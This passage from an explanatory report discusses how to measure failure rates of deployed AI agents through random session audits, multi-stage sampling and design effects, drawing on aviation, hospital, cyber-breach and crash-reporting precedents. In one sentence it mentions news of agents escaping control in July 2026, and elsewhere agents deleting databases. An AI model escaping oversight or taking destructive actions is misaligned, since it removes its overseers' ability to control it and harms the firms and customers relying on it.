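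A company can deal with this by publishing a strict rate, which counts only clear failures with a wrong result, and a loose rate, which adds procedural violations and unclear cases. Suppose the retailer checks 2,000 random refund sessions. The agent paid the wrong amount or person in 34, paid correctly but skipped an identity check in 40, and left records too incomplete to judge in 10. The strict rate is 1.7% (95% interval about 1.1% to 2.3%), and the loose rate is 4.2% (about 3.3% to 5.1%). The 2.5-point difference between the definitions is larger than the sampling error in either rate.

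The company should write both definitions before anyone labels a session, and measure the judge's errors separately for each. It should also publish the counts behind the rates. A reader who considers a skipped identity check a serious failure could then add those 40 sessions to the 34 and get a rate of 3.7%.

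## Who could measure failure rates across many firms?

A retailer that checks a random sample of its sessions learns how often its own refund agent fails, but not how often refund agents fail in general. Measuring the general rate requires a random sample of firms as well as of sessions. A national statistics office is probably best placed to do this, because it already has a list of businesses and experience keeping their answers confidential. It would need outside auditors to check the sessions, though, because a questionnaire can only collect the failures that firms have noticed.

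### Firms, then agents, then sessions

Nobody has a list of all the agent sessions in a country, but a *multi-stage sample* can reach them through a list of businesses. The statistics office draws firms at random from its business register, draws some of the agents that each chosen firm runs, and then draws sessions from those agents' logs. A session's chance of selection is the product of the chances at each stage:

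chance of selection = chance of the firm × chance of the agent within the firm × chance of the session within the agent's log

Suppose the office picks 1 in 100 firms, two of a firm's four agents, and 50 of the 50,000 sessions one of those agents handled in a quarter. Each of those 50 sessions had a 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 200,000, chance of being picked, so it represents 200,000 sessions and has a weight of 200,000. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed sessions in the sample divided by the total weight of all sampled sessions.

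The estimate will be erratic if a few sessions carry most of the weight. To prevent this, the office can give heavier users of agents a larger chance of selection and then draw the same number of sessions from each selected firm. A firm with 1 million sessions would be ten times as likely to be selected as a firm with 100,000, but once selected, each of its sessions would be a tenth as likely to be drawn. Every session would therefore have the same overall chance of being sampled. Business registers list employees and turnover but not agent sessions, so the office would first have to send a short questionnaire to a larger sample of firms. The answers would also provide a national estimate of exposure.

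Some firms can't list their own agents. According to the headline of one Cloud Security Alliance announcement, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. Auditors could look for unlisted agents in login records and in payments to AI suppliers. If a software company runs a retailer's refund agent, auditors would need that company's logs as well as the retailer's payment and warehouse records.

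Reviewers would label the sessions on site, using the same strict and loose definitions at every firm, and take away only counts, such as three strict failures and five loose ones in 100 sessions. The office could then publish totals for groups of at least ten firms, as long as no firm supplied more than half of the sessions. It would also have to publish the margins of error, because outsiders can't calculate them without each firm's counts.

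### 10,000 sessions that are worth 1,700

Sessions at the same firm tend to succeed or fail together because they share instructions, tools and permissions. This correlation multiplies the variance of an estimated failure rate by the *design effect*, 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of sessions sampled from each firm and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 100 sessions from each of 100 firms and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 sessions give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

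Even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences between firms. For example, if agents fail in 1% of sessions at 90 of 100 firms and 11% at the other 10, the average is 2% and the correlation is about 0.05. The 95% interval around an estimate of 2% would run from 1.3% to 2.7%. Ignoring the design effect would narrow it to 1.7% to 2.3%.

The table shows other ways to divide 10,000 sessions, with the same correlation.

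| Firms | Sessions per firm | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 51 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.0 | 1,700 |
| 500 | 20 | 2.0 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 6,900 |

Checking more sessions at the same firms soon adds little information. With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.05 between sessions at the same firm, the sample can never be equivalent to more than 100/0.05, or 2,000, independent sessions, even if a judge model labels every session perfectly.

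But firms are expensive to recruit. If getting access to one firm costs $20,000 and checking a session costs $20, the best number of sessions per firm is roughly:

*b* = √[ (cost per firm / cost per session) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* ]

This gives √(1,000 × 19), or about 138. The design with 100 sessions from each of 100 firms is close to that and would cost $2.2 million. Taking 20 sessions from each of 500 firms would yield three times as much information but cost $10.2 million. The costs and the correlation are both guesses, and nobody appears to have published the correlation for agents. A trial with 20 or 30 firms could give rough estimates of both.

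### Five routes compared

The multi-stage design combines an official survey with outside audits. The table compares those two routes with three others.

| Route | Failures covered | Denominator | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official business survey | Those that a random sample of firms noticed | Firms, or sessions if the survey asks for them | Fair, and high if the law compels answers |
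| Compulsory reports with usage figures | Noticed failures that meet the legal definition | Sessions | Compulsory, but firms may read the definition narrowly |
| Outside audits of random log samples | Noticed and unnoticed ones, at firms that admit auditors | Sessions | Probably low without legal protection |
| Confidential reporting | Those that people notice and choose to report | None | High if reporters gain protection |
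| Pooled data held by a trusted body | Those that show up in members' data | Members' sessions | Fair, but careless firms may stay out |

Confidential reporting is the easiest of these to start, and aviation has the most experience with it.

### Two million reports and no rate

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report unsafe events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days and meets some other conditions. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, 106,087 of them that year.

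Even two million reports do not produce a failure rate. The FAA warns that they should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends, because awareness of the system and motivation to report vary across aviation. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites the system's director as saying that reports of pilots using the wrong runway spiked in 2006 after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky. News of escaped agents may have caused a similar spike in posts about AI in July 2026.

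Reporting can be nearly complete for some events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Such a collision often leaves a mark on the aircraft, and several people have a chance to report it. An agent that deletes a database also leaves evidence that several people could notice and report, unlike one that refunds the wrong item.

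Britain, Canada and Brazil, among others, have set up similar systems for aviation. The model has done worse on American railways, where NASA runs a version. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports and 4,000 rail reports a year. It estimates that processing will cost roughly $3 million for each programme, or about $24 per aviation report and $750 per rail report.

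A voluntary reporting scheme for AI agents might well struggle as the railways' scheme did. Wei and Heim point out that competition discourages AI developers from sharing information, and that the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. An agent scheme could still reveal new kinds of failure, but it would not show how common they are.

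### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

NASA tried to fill the gap in aviation with a random survey. Interviewers telephoned pilots and asked how many hours and flights they had flown recently and how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes and engine failures. The answers covered both failures and exposure. GAO reports that the team completed more than 25,000 interviews with airline pilots between 2001 and 2004. About 80% of the pilots approached took part and the project cost $8.5 million, according to *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News. That is less than $350 per interview, including years of development.

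The Associated Press's anonymous source said the pilots' answers implied that bird strikes, near-collisions in the air and runway incursions were at least twice as common as other official systems indicated. NASA refused to release the data, partly because they could affect the "commercial welfare" of the airlines. Under pressure from Congress, it posted more than 16,000 pages on the last day of 2007, which SpaceNews called hard to decipher. NASA's inspector general recommended publishing a proper analysis as well, but managers declined in March 2008. They had little confidence that anyone could produce an accurate one, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2008).

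The survey also had statistical problems, which the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes. The sampling frame was a public list of certified pilots, and the selection rules produced a sample with too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones. Many answers were implausibly large. On one question, 11 pilots accounted for 338 of the 350 events reported. To protect the pilots' identities, NASA had also removed details such as the month of each interview, so outside researchers could not study changes within a year. The council advised against using the public data for rates or trends. GAO judged the project more favorably, calling it a successful proof of concept whose limitations a new survey could overcome.

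Many of these problems came from relying on pilots' memories. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the team would ideally have sampled flights, but that was not feasible. Because the team surveyed pilots instead, two pilots in the same cockpit could report the same bird strike. This need not distort the rate, because both pilots also count the flight, but it would double a national total unless an analyst corrected for it.

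Agents have an advantage here because their sessions usually leave logs that auditors can sample directly. The National Academies' *Sample Surveys* suggested something similar for aviation, a random sample of data from airliners' flight recorders. For agents, the office should also decide what it will publish, and on what date, before it approaches any firm. Otherwise, firms and officials who dislike the results will have a strong reason to delay them.

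The US crime survey is a more encouraging precedent. Its interviewers spoke to people in about 68,000 households in 2005, and it covers crimes that victims never reported to the police. Federal rules allow only statistical uses of the answers and shield the answers from legal process. A similar rule for agent audits would remove one of firms' main reasons to refuse them, the fear that a plaintiff will obtain the results. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had such protection. The rule should cover the auditors' labels but not the firm's own logs, so that a customer who lost money could still use the logs in court.

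### What Britain's cyber survey can count

The British government already runs a random-sample survey of cyber breaches, which firms also prefer to hide. Its 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey covered 2,180 businesses, of which 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The share was 67% for medium-sized businesses and 74% for large ones. Such a survey is a much better basis for a national figure than the security vendors' surveys of agent incidents, because the sample is random and the government has no product to sell. Taking part is voluntary, though, so the result could be too low if firms that decline have more breaches than firms that answer.

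The 43% is the share of firms that had at least one event, so it has the same weakness as the vendors' headline figures. Larger firms face more attacks and probably have more staff looking for them. Most of the affected businesses reported phishing, which includes fraudulent emails that did no damage. A business that failed to notice a serious breach counts as having had none.

Adding a few questions about agents to a survey like this would cost little. If firms also reported their number of sessions, the government would have a measure of exposure within a year. It still wouldn't learn how many refunds were wrong, because most firms don't know.

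### Hospitals that read the records

Medicine has the best evidence on how much firms miss. The inspector general of the US health department took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 and had doctors review their records. The resulting 2010 report estimated that 13.5% of such patients suffered a serious adverse event during their stay and another 13.5% suffered temporary harm. A 2012 follow-up found that the hospitals' own incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of these events.

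Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even bigger gap at three American hospitals. Reviewers searched 795 patient records for warning signs, such as an antidote to an overdose, then examined the flagged records closely. They found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reports contained four.

Hospitals thus recorded about one event in seven in the first study and roughly one in 90 in the second. The studies defined events differently and covered different hospitals, but the contrast is a good reason not to borrow an under-reporting multiplier from another setting, let alone another industry. It is also a good reason to use random audits, which do not depend on anyone reporting the failure.

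An outside auditor of agents would need to prevent the firm from cleaning up its logs. The auditor, not the firm, should draw the sample, and only after the quarter has ended. Each night, the firm could send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match if somebody later altered or removed a session. The auditor could also compare the number of sessions in the log with the bills from the firm's AI suppliers. A firm could still behave better during the audited quarter, but if it could be audited at any time, that would be hard to distinguish from real improvement.

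The closest thing to a cross-firm audit of agent failures in 2026 was METR's pilot study of agents inside four AI developers. It assessed risk rather than estimating a failure rate, and it covered no retailers, banks or hospitals. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a pilot that samples agent sessions at random across many deployers.

### Crash reports without the miles

Compulsory reporting prevents companies from refusing to disclose failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires a usage figure. US regulators did not require companies to report mileage with their automated-car crashes, so Mengesha and colleagues' rate for 2025 ranges from 4.4 to 7.5 crashes per million miles. Adding one number to each company's form would have removed most of that uncertainty. This is a reasonable requirement, since California has long made companies that test self-driving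 cars report their annual mileage.

An equivalent rule for agents could require each large deployer to report its monthly sessions alongside its known failures, but firms that looked harder for failures would report higher rates. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 failures in 100,000 sessions, but one finds 500 of them and the other finds 50. They would report failure rates of 0.5% and 0.05%, although the true rate is 1% at both. If a regulator punished the first firm for its higher rate, the second would have a reason not to look harder. Random audits at some of the reporting firms could show what share of failures each finds, and the regulator could then correct the figures.

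Firms can also exploit the wording of a rule. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, perhaps because firms became more careful.

Some firms leave important facts out of their reports. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator did not mention the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could discover the omission because there was a victim and a video. An unreported failure that appears only in a refund agent's log would be much harder to find without an audit.

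Severity thresholds are another limitation, because the American AI laws mostly cover only catastrophes. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm. A law limited to catastrophes would therefore leave out nearly everything that a failure rate should count.

### Pooling data

Firms might prefer to send their figures to a body they trust. US airlines do this through a system for sharing and analysing safety data. In 2009 the National Academies called the system promising but thought it unlikely ever to cover all of aviation, particularly private flying and small carriers in remote areas.

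A retail association could collect failure rates for its members' refund agents. Each member would contribute its sessions and checked failures and receive the group's average in return. A retailer with a 4% failure rate might not know its rate was high until it saw that other members averaged 2%. Access to that comparison would give firms a reason to take part that an official survey doesn't offer.

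However, the average would describe only the association's members, so the association should publish their market share along with the rate. An insurer could widen the membership by covering only firms that participate, but firms would then have a reason to understate their failure rates.

### What people have proposed for AI

Most proposals for AI concern incident reports rather than random samples. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and others, and reports from the public, all with a common set of required details. It also proposed an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. At the time, the main AI incident databases relied almost entirely on the public. Dixon and Frase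 wanted a common format partly because voluntary schemes in American healthcare had produced gaps and data that nobody could compare.

Wei and Heim (2025) are more cautious about copying any one industry. They set out seven choices for the designer of a reporting system, including who reports, to whom, which events count, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. They also warn against fragmentation of the kind seen in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

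In a European poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If people treat agents the same way, most complaints will reach deployers, which suggests that a scheme for agents should begin with them. The current European and American rules apply mainly to developers.

Both proposals would improve the record of failures, but failure reports cannot provide a count of the sessions that went well. Srivastava and Sah argue that the most direct way to get denominators for failure rates is to partner with organisations that deploy AI, which can share their private audit data.

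Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models require companies to monitor their systems after release, but do not specify how to analyse the data. The European Commission could recommend a random sample of sessions with a published denominator. This would build on an existing duty, although it would reach the companies that provide AI systems and models more easily than the firms that only use them.

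### Surveys that keep up with agents

The most serious practical objection to an official survey is that it would be too slow. NASA started its project to survey pilots in 1997 but did not begin the full interviews until 2001. A deployer may change its agent's model several times a year, so a survey that took four years to prepare would measure agents that no longer existed when the results came out.

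Most of that delay comes from setting up the survey, which only has to be done once. The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they use AI. For audits, the slow steps are recruiting firms, agreeing on definitions and getting access to logs. After that, drawing a new sample could take days.

The office could therefore return to the same 100 firms each quarter and check 25 sessions at each. It would still check 10,000 sessions a year, but each quarter's 2,500 would give about the same precision as 1,100 independent sessions, because only 25 come from any one firm. At a failure rate of 2%, the quarterly margin of error would be about ±0.8 percentage points. Checking 100 sessions at each of a different set of 25 firms each quarter would give a margin of ±1.3 points for the same number of checks.

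Keeping the same firms also makes it easier to tell whether agents have improved, because a change in the rate can't come from a change in the sample. But the office should replace some of the firms each year, since new firms start using agents and the audited ones may become unusually careful. It should also record which model and which version of the agent handled each session. If a supplier's update in May doubled the failure rate, a single figure for the whole quarter would partly hide the increase, but separate rates for the old and new versions could reveal it.
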